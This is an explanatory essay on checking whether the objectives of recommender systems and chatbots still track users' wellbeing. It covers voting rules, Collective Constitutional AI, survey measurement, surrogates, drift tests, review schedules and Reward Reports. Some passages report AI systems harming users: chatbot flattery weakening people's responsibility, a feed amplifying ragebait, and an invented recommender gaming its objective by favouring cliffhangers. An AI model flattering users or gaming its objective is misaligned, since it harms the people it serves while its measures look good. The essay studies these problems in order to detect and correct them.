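The choice of voting rule can decide the result. Suppose 55 viewers rank three home screens A, B, C and another 45 rank them B, C, A. Under majority rule, A wins. The Borda rule gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so B wins with 145 points to A's 110 and C's 45, which suits the 45 viewers who like A least. Without C, A would have won by 55 to 45. Including C changed the winner even though C could never have won, since everyone prefers B to it. Whoever drafts the options therefore has some control over the outcome.

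Social choice theorists study rules for combining individual preferences into a group decision. They state properties that a good rule should have, called axioms, and prove which rules have them. The field's best-known result, by the economist Kenneth Arrow, concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions: the group ranks A above B whenever everyone does, the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two, and no single person's preferences always determine the group's.

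Chatbot developers face this problem too. Halpern's *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the usual training methods compress people's preferences into a single score for everyone. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) says that when raters disagree, a reward model is "performing an act of aggregation". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses a result that links this kind of training to the Borda voting rule, and concludes that developers often apply a voting rule without meaning to. They would do better to choose one deliberately.

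*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes using the axioms to test how well an AI system takes account of stakeholders' preferences. One axiom is that giving your view should never leave you worse off. Some reasonable voting rules violate it, such as one that drops the option with the fewest first choices and then compares the other two. Suppose 30 people rank the options A, B, C, another 28 rank them B, C, A, and 42 rank them C, A, B. B drops out, and C beats A by 70 to 30. If three of A's supporters had not voted, A would have dropped out instead and B would have beaten C by 55 to 42. Those three prefer B to C, so they got a worse result by voting.

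Rankings also leave out how much people gain or lose. In the earlier example, the ten people who lose 20 points would have ten votes, the same as if they lost one point each. The mean accounts for the size of the loss, but only if points are comparable between people. A right or a threshold can protect the ten people without adding up everyone's points.

### A constitution written by the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used a voting rule designed to stop a majority from overriding a minority. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a *constitution*, a written list of principles that the AI itself uses to judge answers. The researchers asked 1,002 US adults to help write a new one. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant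 statements, 275 remained.

Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score, its *group-aware consensus*, was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Whatever the groups' sizes, a statement supported by 95% of one group and 40% of the other scores 0.38, while one supported by 80% of each scores 0.64. The researchers' final cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85% support in each group.

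About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's, but the public's emphasised objectivity and accessibility more. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on language and maths tests, but the one with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. Its answers also matched the opinions of every US political group less closely, by two to three percentage points, which the researchers attribute to it refusing more often to give an opinion. The lower match isn't necessarily a flaw, because the participants had asked for impartiality, and an impartial model need not share their opinions.

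*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because either group can block a statement that the other supports. But it protects only groups the software finds. The smaller group had 386 members, so ten dissenters would lower its agreement by less than three percentage points. If the public voted on the change in the earlier example, the 1% who lose 20 points would hardly affect the score.

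Huang and colleagues also selected each principle separately and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. This makes agreement look easier than it is, since most people can support both free speech and safety until they have to choose between them. The tests didn't directly measure whether the model follows its constitution, and they weren't designed to show whether it improves anyone's wellbeing.

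*Beyond Preferences* (2026), a project to derive principles from people's reasons and values, recruited 101 people to evaluate its results. It asked 51 of them which of two constitutions they would prefer for themselves and, separately, which they would prefer for the US population. A wellbeing check could use the same distinction, because people may enjoy a feature and still think it is bad for others. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the constitutions of publicly backed national models go through repeated rounds of drafting, testing, criticism and refinement, which would give the public more than one chance to correct them.

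### Cost, turnout and token consultation

Participation can take a lot of time and effort. The food-rescue project took a year, and eight of its 23 participants dropped out. Fabian and colleagues accept that citizen-led policymaking is slow and costly, but argue that the effort should be proportionate to the stakes. The video service could use an ordinary survey to choose a thumbnail style and hold a longer deliberation on whether to keep maximising minutes watched. Lee and colleagues' method also reduces the effort per decision, because each participant's model can vote on thousands of later donations, at least until that person's views change.

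Participants are often unrepresentative. Nearly all of the food-rescue participants were white. Lee and colleagues attribute this to recruiting volunteers, and planned to recruit from minorities directly in future. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports similar selection problems in experiments that OpenAI funded through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but couldn't do so by race. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, who may still be affected by it.

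Even a representative sample of 1,002 people would include only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. A team that wants to understand such a group has to recruit more of its members, and can then weight their answers down when estimating the population mean.

Participants may also put their own interests first, as when residents block new housing. Fabian and colleagues reply that people's views often change when they have to work with other stakeholders and experts. They cite waste sites in Canada, where similar methods reduced local opposition.

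Token consultation is harder to prevent, because an organisation can ask for people's views and then ignore them. In 2010–11 the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public what mattered to them. According to research that Fabian and colleagues cite, the office almost entirely overlooked what people wrote in their own words and relied on tick-box answers in categories that experts had chosen. Fabian and colleagues recommend that participants be able to check afterwards how decision-makers used their contributions, and they mention a proposal to let citizens' panels suspend a decision. They expect a well-designed, transparent process to prevent abuse, but don't show that it would work in a company whose revenue depends on the answer.

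The team can test its consultation against non-imposition, an axiom from social choice theory that requires every option to be able to win. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* applies this axiom to AI systems. If the video service would keep maximising minutes watched whatever its stakeholders said, its consultation fails the test, however many people took part. The team can apply the test before it asks anyone, by writing down which answers would lead it to change M.

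## Measuring whether the objective still tracks wellbeing

Once the video service's team has decided whose wellbeing counts, it has to find out whether raising the objective still improves that wellbeing. The service records M, minutes watched, automatically. Nobody can compute G, so the team needs a measure of wellbeing, W, and has to see whether changes that raise M also tend to raise W. It could do this in six steps:

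1. Choose a W that the company doesn't optimise.
2. Test whether W really measures wellbeing.
3. Collect W from a random sample of the people the service affects, including a holdout.
4. Compare each change's effect on M with its effect on W, across many experiments.
5. Break the results down by group.
6. Repeat the comparison later with the same questions.

Much of the evidence on how well the later steps work comes from experiments and holdouts that large platforms already run for their business metrics.

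### An outcome the company doesn't optimise

Keeping W out of the recommender's formula isn't enough, because a platform can maximise it in other ways. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, distinguishes four ways to maximise a metric. A platform can make it a company-wide goal, a team's target for the next six to twelve months, the test for launching a feature, or a term in the ranking formula.

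Suppose the video service launches only the changes that raise scores on a satisfaction survey. The recommender never uses the survey, but after a few hundred launches the company has selected for whatever raises the scores, including changes that affect only how people fill in the survey. A team that wants to use the survey in launch decisions could keep a different measure to check whether the objective still tracks wellbeing.

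Many companies also use survey answers in the ranking itself. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using questions about individual items, such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Few users see any given question, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Predicted satisfaction is therefore a poor choice for W, and real answers are a better one.

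### Testing construct validity

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. Stray and colleagues list several tests for it. Suppose the video team wants to ask "How satisfied were you with yesterday evening?" on a scale from 1 to 10.

- **Face validity:** is the measure plausible? It is, since the service mostly affects people's evenings.
- **Content validity:** does it cover all the relevant parts of the concept? It doesn't, because it leaves out the next morning and the partner kept awake by the screen. The team could add a question about sleep and put both questions to partners too.
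- **Convergent validity:** does it agree with measures that researchers already accept? The team can give some viewers an established wellbeing questionnaire as well and compare the answers.
- **Discriminant validity:** does it capture something that other metrics don't? If the answers rise and fall almost exactly with minutes watched, the team has measured M twice.

The measure also has to be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree. Poor reliability makes a good measure look invalid. If two measures have a true correlation of 0.7 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the team will observe a correlation of about 0.7 × √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.44. The team should therefore check reliability before rejecting the evening question for agreeing poorly with the questionnaire.

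A measure can be valid for one group and misleading for another. Stray and colleagues give the example of dwell time, the time a person spends on an item. If older users read more slowly, their dwell time will overstate how satisfied they are.

Validity can also change over time. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that psychologists designed standard wellbeing questionnaires to be stable across times and places, so they may miss what matters in a service that changes quickly. Updating the questions with the community helps, but then a fall in W might come from the new wording. To deal with this, the team can keep a few questions fixed for years and ask the old and new versions side by side whenever it changes the others.

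### Self-report, behaviour and interviews

| Source | What it detects | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as clicks and minutes | What nearly every user does, including things they forget | Defaults, habit and provocation look like preference |
| Self-report in surveys | Experiences that logs don't record, such as regret | Answers depend on wording, and people miss slow changes in themselves |
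| Interviews | Reasons, and problems the team didn't think to ask about | They reach few people, and there is no agreed way to turn them into metrics |

Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document on an option to hide like counts. The document reports that 0.72% of users turned the option on themselves, while 35% left it on when it was the default. The default had such a large effect that neither figure shows how many people wanted to hide the counts.

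Replies are another ambiguous signal. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* describes research in which users, especially Democrats, replied to object to posts that clashed with their values. The algorithm learned from these replies as if they were signs of interest and showed the users more such posts.

Surveys can find harms that automatic classifiers miss. Whether a message amounts to harassment may depend on what has happened between the two people, which is information a classifier doesn't have. In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying users reported less severe but no less common, so a count of bullying incidents would have shown no improvement.

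Survey answers are sensitive to wording, though. Several participants at the workshop had often found that users answered quite differently when asked how angry a post made them than when asked how angry it would make others. Several also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues add that a company could try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a change it already wants, so the team should settle on its questions before it sees any results.

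Interviews are most useful for interpreting the other two sources. Suppose viewers who watch after midnight report worse evenings, and several of them explain in interviews that they watch to pass the time when they can't sleep. Sleeplessness, rather than late viewing, may be making their evenings worse. A few interviews can't show how common this is, but they give the team an explanation to test in an experiment.

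In the Twitter survey by Milli and colleagues, the ranking that kept people on the platform longer also picked political tweets they said they wanted less. Those tweets made users 0.37 standard deviations angrier than the newest-first ones did. Time on the platform doesn't distinguish anger from enjoyment, because people may stay longer in either case.

Milli and colleagues chose their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. But they recruited from a crowd-working site, and their sample skewed young, with 53% of participants aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. The algorithm also influenced the newest-first feed, since people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them. And a single survey can't show whether the gap between M and what users say they want is growing.

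Ranking tweets by users' answers left attacks on the other political side about as common as before. Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent for each tweet, so many tweets tied. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking these ties in favor of tweets that didn't attack political opponents, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side. A team could use self-reports in this way to measure what users want, and add a separate measure of effects on other people.

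### Whom to ask, and for how long

The heaviest users generate most of the clicks and are the easiest to survey, so the team needs a random sample. It should draw the sample before a change and keep surveying the same people, even if they leave the service. Suppose 1,000 viewers rate their evenings at 6 on average. A new recommender lowers the ratings of 100 of them to 3, and those 100 cancel. A survey inside the app reaches only the other 900 and still finds an average of 6, but the average for the original sample is 5.7.

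A holdout shows how much of a change came from the service, but only if it lasts long enough. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms exempt some users from design changes for 12 months or more, publish the combined results and allow independent audits. Even a long holdout misses some effects, such as a new ranking leading publishers to write angrier headlines, because people in the holdout see those headlines too.

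The sample also has to be large. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A team needs about 6,300 answers from each group in the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 39,000 for an effect of 0.02. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that frequent surveys annoy users, so the team can't just ask everyone every week.

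Answers to a narrow survey question shift more easily than answers to a broad one. When Instagram hid like counts in an experiment, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general wellbeing didn't change measurably. The video team could therefore ask users about sleep and regret about their evening in its ordinary experiments, and save a broad wellbeing questionnaire for long holdouts.

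A null result on a broad measure doesn't prove that ranking has no effect on people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. The earlier Facebook and Instagram experiments had found no such effect. The X experiment shows that ranking can sometimes change a broad attitude within weeks, though political opinion isn't the same as wellbeing.

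A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If an average loss of 0.05 standard deviations falls entirely on one viewer in ten, those viewers lose 0.5 each. A team that already suspects who they are can detect the loss with only about 63 of them on each side of the comparison, assuming their answers vary as much as everyone else's. This is a good reason to break results down by group, however the team weighs one group's loss against another's gain.

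The team should name the groups in advance. If it tests 20 groups at the 5% level and the change affects none of them, it can expect one apparent effect by chance. It can correct for the number of tests, as Milli and colleagues did for their 26 outcomes, or check a surprising result in a new sample of people.

### Do short experiments predict long-run effects?

Companies rarely wait a year before launching a feature, so they have to judge its long-run effects from early results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about this problem with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most agreed that the short- and long-run effects of a change usually have the same sign, although their sizes can differ a lot. At Pinterest, for example, a change to notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and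 by 2.5% in the long run.

The best figure comes from Netflix, where the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. This is good evidence that Netflix rarely needs to wait the extra six weeks for these decisions.

Agreement between launch decisions made at two weeks and at two months is limited evidence about wellbeing, because two months is short compared with the time it takes for poor sleep or a neglected friendship to affect someone's life. High agreement can also arise partly by chance. If a company launched only 10% of the changes it tested, the two sets of decisions would agree 82% of the time even if they were unrelated, because most decisions would be not to launch. A large platform runs at least 10,000 experiments a year, so a 5% disagreement rate would affect at least 500 of them.

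The known reversals are also concentrated in the changes that matter most here, which are changes to the quality of what people see. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that demote things like clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (items shown to them). If Facebook had stopped the test then, it would have concluded that the quality terms reduced activity. After two years, the users with fewer quality terms were less active than others.

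YouTube had a similar result when it demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. Time spent on Facebook also fell when the company began sending only relevant notifications, then rose above the control group's level after a year.

One likely reason is that people take time to learn whether a service is worth returning to. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users first put more effort into refining their searches and only gradually began to return less often. Sigerson and colleagues suspect that reversals get too much attention in published work because they are interesting, but also say that systematic public evidence is scarce. A wellbeing team shouldn't rely on the general rule when it tests a change in quality.

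### Surrogates and the surrogate paradox

A surrogate is a short-term measure used to predict a long-term outcome. The simplest kind is the short-term version of the outcome itself, such as this week's sleep when predicting next year's. The workshop's participants found this surprisingly hard to improve on. A *surrogate index* combines several short-term measures into one prediction.

A surrogate can be positively related to the outcome and still predict the wrong sign for a particular change, which is known as the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose that, in the video service's past experiments, each extra point of satisfaction in the first week went with half a point of extra wellbeing a year later. Autoplay raises first-week satisfaction by two points, so the team predicts a gain of one point. But autoplay also costs viewers sleep, which takes three points off their wellbeing without affecting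 how they rate the first week:

effect on wellbeing = (0.5 × 2) − 3 = −2

The surrogate fails because autoplay affects wellbeing other than through satisfaction. A surrogate can also fail because its relationship with the outcome was never causal. Viewers with plenty of free time may watch more and be happier, in which case getting a busy viewer to watch more won't make her happier. This is why Sigerson and colleagues prefer surrogates learned from experiments to those learned by comparing users. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on comparing users often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

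Surrogates learned from experiments also have limits. One that works for changes to ranking may be useless for notifications, and a surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once a team optimizes for it. One participant gave the example of a company that learns that activity on day seven predicts activity on day sixty, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-seven activity rises but no longer predicts day-sixty activity as it did before.

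A company can find out whether a surrogate still works only by running some experiments for the full period. Even a few help, although it needs many more to build a surrogate index from experiments alone.

### Retention is still a proxy

This evidence has a serious limitation when applied to wellbeing, because the long-run outcome in most of these experiments is retention, meaning whether people keep using the service. Sigerson and colleagues' standard case is predicting the number of daily users after six months. A short-term metric can predict that number perfectly and still provide no information about whether those users are better off.

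Retention has some merit as a proxy for wellbeing. People can leave a service that wastes their time, so a company that aims to keep them for years has more reason to avoid clickbait than one that counts clicks. The Facebook and YouTube results fit this. But people also stay out of habit, or because their friends are there. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on personalised feeds, cites studies in which people reported better wellbeing after leaving social media altogether, an outcome that lowers retention.

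The mismatch may be greater for chatbots. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that developers train chatbots on users' immediate preferences and assume that this will benefit users over time. They review the evidence on four aspects of wellbeing: thinking skills, relationships, emotional life, and identity and agency. In one study, cancer specialists who used AI for a year were more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. Other research found that flattery from AI systems made people less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict or repair the relationship.

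In cases like these, satisfaction and retention could both rise because of the harm. A specialist whose own judgement has weakened needs the tool more and may be more grateful for it. Her employer would detect the loss only by testing her from time to time without the tool, because satisfaction surveys and usage logs don't measure how well she works unaided.

Denton and colleagues review other people's studies and don't estimate how common such harms are. They say training methods are not the only cause. They also cite some favourable evidence, including findings that AI companions improved the long-term wellbeing of people who already had moderate social networks. Their review gives a good reason to measure skills and relationships directly, but it doesn't show that chatbots make most users worse off.

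WIRED's *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better* describes a plan by Meta and outside researchers to optimize Facebook's feed for a longer-term outcome than the next click. Over three months, the researchers would repeatedly ask consenting users about good experiences on the feed, such as spending time with friends and getting useful advice. They would model how the answers depended on what each person had seen, then repeat the experiment with a feed chosen to improve the predicted answers. The contract guaranteed publication and let the researchers explain publicly if the project stopped. The article appeared before the experiment ran, so it contains no results.

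If the method worked, it would show that a platform can adjust a feed using what people report over months. But the survey would then become part of M, and the company would need another measure to check it. The researchers don't claim that their questions are the right ones for Meta to prioritise, and they say there is no consensus on which measures to use.

In Northwestern University's two-month experiment on demoting the heaviest posters, participants also answered weekly surveys about their experience and their feelings towards political opponents. Weekly answers can show whether an effect is growing or fading, which a single survey at the end can't.

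### A drift test

The last step is to repeat the comparison and see whether M has become a worse guide to W. In an invented example, the video service runs 40 experiments in its first year. For each one, the team calculates the effects on minutes watched and on viewers' ratings of their evenings. The two effects have the same sign in 36 experiments, or 90%. Two years later, they have the same sign in 26 of 40 experiments, or 65%.

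The fall is 25 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 40 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 40) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 points. The fall is therefore nearly three standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 42 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the team can't say whether the decline is slight or severe.

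This calculation treats the 40 experiments as independent. If they were ten ideas with four nearly identical versions of each, the standard error would be closer to 18 points, and the fall could easily be due to chance.

Even a real fall in agreement doesn't have to mean that the objective has drifted. The team should rule out some other causes first.

Agreement may have fallen because the early experiments tested big improvements and the later ones tested minor adjustments. When a true effect is small, noise often gives the estimate the wrong sign. Even if M and W always truly moved together and the team measured M's sign perfectly, shrinking the typical effect on evenings to about three-tenths of its earlier size would lower agreement from 90% to 65%. The team can check this by rerunning some of the later experiments with many more viewers.

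Overall agreement between the two measures can fall just because the mix of experiments changes. Suppose they agree in 95% of ranking experiments and 45% of notification experiments, and neither rate has changed. If the first 40 experiments included 36 on ranking and 4 on notifications, and the later 40 included 16 on ranking and 24 on notifications, overall agreement would fall from 90% to 65%. M would be a poor guide to the effects of notifications, but no worse than it was two years earlier.

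If the service launched only changes that improved both measures, and the first year's records include only launched changes, the two measures will appear to agree almost perfectly that year. The records for both periods need to include the changes the team rejected.

Shared noise can make the two measures agree even in a placebo experiment, where both groups get the same recommender. One group may happen to contain more people with free time, who watch more and enjoy their evenings more, so both measures will favour that group. If minutes and evening ratings have a correlation of 0.45 across viewers, the measured effects on the two will agree in sign in about 65% of placebo experiments. The later result of 26 in 40 is therefore what the team would expect if M had become useless as a guide to W.

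Sigerson and colleagues describe a way to remove this noise. The team randomly splits each experiment in two and takes the effect on minutes from one half and the effect on evenings from the other. In placebo experiments, the two effects will then agree only about half the time. The team has to use the same method in both periods, because introducing the split only in the second period would by itself lower agreement.

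Counting disagreements in sign also ignores the size and direction of the effects. Among the 14 later disagreements, the most dangerous are those where minutes rise and evenings get worse, because a service that follows M will launch those changes. Where minutes fall and evenings improve, the service misses a beneficial change but does no new harm. One large loss of sleep may matter more than a dozen tiny gains, so the team should look at the estimated effects as well as the count.

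If the fall remains after these checks, the team can repeat some of the first year's experiments with the same changes, questions and number of viewers. Suppose longer previews once raised both minutes and evening ratings, but now raise minutes and lower ratings. The change and the measure are the same, so the difference must come from the viewers, their circumstances or the rest of the service. A holdout group still on the old recommender can help the team find out which.

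## When to review the objective, who decides, and what is recorded

The video service's team now has evidence that minutes watched have become a worse guide to how viewers rate their evenings. Nothing changes for viewers until someone with the authority to replace the objective acts on that evidence. The invented case below traces the decision from the first warning to a new objective, and then back again.

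### One review from start to finish

The team reviews its objective on a fixed date every six months. Under its written rules, a review starts early if minutes and evening ratings move in the same direction in fewer than 75% of experiments, if ratings fall for any group named in advance, or if the stakeholder panel requests one. Agreement between minutes and ratings has dropped to 65%, so the review starts in March instead of June. The threshold has to be in writing because a team with launches planned can always find a reason to wait for another month of data.

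The engineers first check whether the problem is a weak recommender or the objective itself. When they let the recommender choose from more titles, minutes watched rise but ratings fall, and viewers prefer home screens that score lower on M. The objective is therefore at fault, so the team stops strengthening the recommender until the review ends. In interviews, many viewers say they had meant to stop watching an episode earlier, but autoplay started the next one.

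The engineers propose counting only the minutes from titles that viewers start themselves. They also list two alternatives: keeping the old objective but switching autoplay off, and changing nothing. Before testing any of them, they write down the result they expect (ratings up by at least 0.05 standard deviations) and the results that would make them drop the proposal.

The trial runs for three months and collects ratings from 40,000 viewers for each option. Under the new objective, total viewing falls by 3% and ratings rise by 0.06 standard deviations. But ratings fall among viewers who find a remote control hard to use and depend on autoplay.

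Five people decide, and none earns a bonus based on minutes watched. The finance department reports what the change would cost and the product manager argues her case, but neither has a vote. The five adopt the new objective for everyone except the viewers who depend on autoplay. They also agree to restore the old objective if ratings fall below those of a holdout group that still uses it. The record includes the evidence, the rejected options, and the objection of one member who wanted to switch autoplay off.

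By November, the recommender has learnt to favour cliffhangers, because they get viewers to press play themselves. The counted minutes rise, but ratings fall below the holdout group's. The team is able to restore the old objective within a week because it kept the old recommender running and had already agreed on the condition for reverting. The team knows the old objective is flawed, so restoring it immediately starts another review, which first considers switching autoplay off.

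### The problem of pace

The first review took four months to reach a decision, during which the recommender could have changed every day. Van der Maden and colleagues consider this difference in speed a fundamental challenge. Life satisfaction barely changes from week to week, so the effects that should guide a system appear long after the system has changed.

Managers also work on short cycles. A company that ties its executives' goals to users' wellbeing may not see progress within a quarter, but its shareholders expect results every quarter. The company may then give up too early, for example by disbanding a wellbeing taskforce before its work could take effect.

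Van der Maden and colleagues draw on the writer Stewart Brand's theory of *pace layers*, which says that different systems evolve at different speeds. They don't expect wellbeing or optimisation to change speed much, so they recommend a layer of measurement between the two. Netflix, for instance, could ask viewers how their viewing habits affect their daily lives, sleep and long-term goals. The answers would arrive sooner than a change in life satisfaction and be more informative than clicks.

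The recommendation is sensible, but the speeds are less fixed than this suggests. A company can't control how quickly its users' lives change, but it does choose how often to retrain its models, launch features and set targets. Some parts of wellbeing also change quickly. A viewer knows the next morning that she slept badly, even if it takes a year of bad nights to lower her satisfaction with life.

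### How often to review

A simple invented model shows what a team trades off when it sets the interval between reviews. Suppose each review removes the whole mismatch between M and G. The loss to stakeholders then starts again from zero and grows by d points a month as people and circumstances change. After T months the loss is running at dT points a month, so its average over the interval is dT/2. Each review costs c points, including staff time, participants' time and disruption, which comes to c/T a month. In total,

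average monthly cost = c/T + dT/2

Reviewing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. Their total is lowest where its slope is zero, so −c/T² + d/2 = 0, which gives T = √(2c/d). With c = 8 and d = 1, the team should review every 4 months, for a total of 2 + 2 = 4 points a month.

The team also has to work with old data. If its wellbeing measurements are three months old, each review fits the objective to conditions three months earlier, so the loss starts at 3 points a month instead of zero. This adds 3 points to the average monthly loss, however often the team reviews the objective.

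| Months between reviews | Cost of reviewing | Growing mismatch | Old data | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 3 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 3 | 9.7 |

Even if reviews were free and continuous, the cost would not fall below 3 points a month. Getting the measurements after one month instead of three would save 2 points a month, as much as making every review 75% cheaper. This is a good argument for van der Maden and colleagues' intermediate layer, provided the faster measures predict the slower ones.

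The exact interval matters less. Reviewing twice or half as often as the ideal adds only one point a month, which is reassuring because no team will know c and d precisely.

In the model, every review reaches the right answer. Suppose instead that in one review in ten, the team mistakes noise for a change in people's needs and installs a worse objective, which loses 100 points before they reverse it. The expected loss from a review rises from 8 to 18 points, and the best interval becomes six months. More frequent reviews also make false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed and the team tests for change at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 14% with three independent reviews and 46% with twelve.

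The model also assumes that the mismatch grows steadily. A pandemic or a new feature can create a large mismatch overnight, so the team needs warning signs as well as a schedule. The growth rate also depends partly on the system, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for an updated objective holds only if the system moves slowly enough between updates. If a stronger recommender raises d from 1 to 4, the best interval falls to two months, but the three-month delay now causes a loss of 12 points a month. Slowing the recommender down would then help more than any change to the schedule.

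Finally, the model adds everyone's losses together, so a team that has promised to protect a particular group may have to review earlier than the formula indicates.

### Keeping a record of the objective

Two years later, a new engineer at the video service may well propose counting only the minutes that viewers start themselves. Without a record, the team could repeat the whole episode. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for keeping such a record. The proposal covers reinforcement learning systems, which learn by acting and receiving a numerical reward, and other systems that developers keep retraining on data from their use, such as most recommenders.

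A *Reward Report* describes what a system optimises for and why, whereas the more familiar *model card* describes a trained model and its performance. Its authors keep updating a Reward Report after deployment. The report has six sections, shown here with entries for the invented service.

| Section | What it covers | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when this objective was active | Version 4, July to November |
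| Optimisation intent | The aim in plain words, the metrics in the objective, the metrics kept out of it, and known failures | Counts minutes viewers start themselves; evening ratings kept out |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can contest decisions | Viewers, partners and film-makers; the panel can demand a review |
| Implementation | How engineers built and measured the reward | A minute counts only if the viewer pressed play |
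| Evaluation | Tests before and after launch, and how far to trust them | Three-month trial, too short to reveal the cliffhangers |
| System maintenance | The next review, events that bring it forward, and a changelog | Version 3 restored in November, with reasons |

The second section is especially useful for a wellbeing check. It separates *performance metrics*, which form part of the reward or help designers tune the system, from *oversight metrics*, which people monitor but leave out of the reward. Designers have to explain why they left out each oversight metric. If somebody later wants to add evening ratings to the recommender's formula, they can read in the report that the team needs those ratings to check the formula.

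According to Gilbert and colleagues, the changelog is the main way their documentation differs from other kinds. Each entry gives the date of a change, the reason for it in light of earlier reports, and what the organisation has learnt since. Events that can bring a review forward include a metric crossing a safety threshold and a demand from a stakeholder group with the power to require an audit. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) adds that recording the effects of each change would help regulators write better-targeted rules.

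Gilbert and colleagues tried the format on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta designed to improve from user feedback and released in August 2022. They corresponded with its designers and used Meta's published model cards. The exercise raised questions about how often Meta would retrain the language model, which outputs would lead it to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto the chatbot's public operation. These questions are worth asking any company that says its system learns from users.

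The example shows that people can write such a report, but no one has tested whether keeping one leads to better decisions. A company could also write the report to justify a decision it had already made. The video team made this harder by recording its expected results before the trial.

### What standards and laws require

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that writes technical standards, issued IEEE 7010 in 2020 as a procedure for assessing how an AI system affects wellbeing. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who were members of the group that wrote it, explain it in *IEEE 7010*. It is a "recommended practice", which sets out what organisations should do if they adopt it. That is stronger than a guide, which sets out what they may do, and weaker than a full standard, which sets out what they must do to comply.

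The procedure has five activities, which an organisation repeats as it learns more. The organisation first answers five questions about what the system is, what need it meets, who uses it (including people it wasn't meant for), who else it might affect, and what good and harm it is likely to do. It then asks users and other stakeholders similar questions. A company that sells AI to schools, for example, should expect to talk to students, teachers, parents and administrators.

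Next, the organisation builds a dashboard of indicators from twelve domains, such as health, work, community and education. It records the source of each indicator, the reason for choosing it, and any changes to the wording. Then it plans its data collection, including repeated measurements and a baseline, which is easy to forget. A company that starts measuring sleep a year after launch can't compare the result with how people slept before launch.

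Schiff and colleagues say a hallmark of the standard is that its indicators are based on validated research. But many of them measure whole countries and would hardly change because of one product. The standard allows organisations to adapt the indicators, though this makes results somewhat harder to compare. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends documenting these assessments rigorously so that organisations keep improving their systems. IEEE 7010 is voluntary, however, and a company can follow it and still keep its objective when an indicator falls.

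The European Union's Digital Services Act is legally binding, and its heaviest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, at least once a year and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, and lists adapting their recommender systems as one way to do so. Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year.

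These articles come close to creating a legal duty to review an objective, both on a schedule and when a trigger occurs. But the duty concerns harm, so a platform could respond to a risk by filtering out some videos and keep maximising minutes watched, without having to show that its objective meets anyone's needs.

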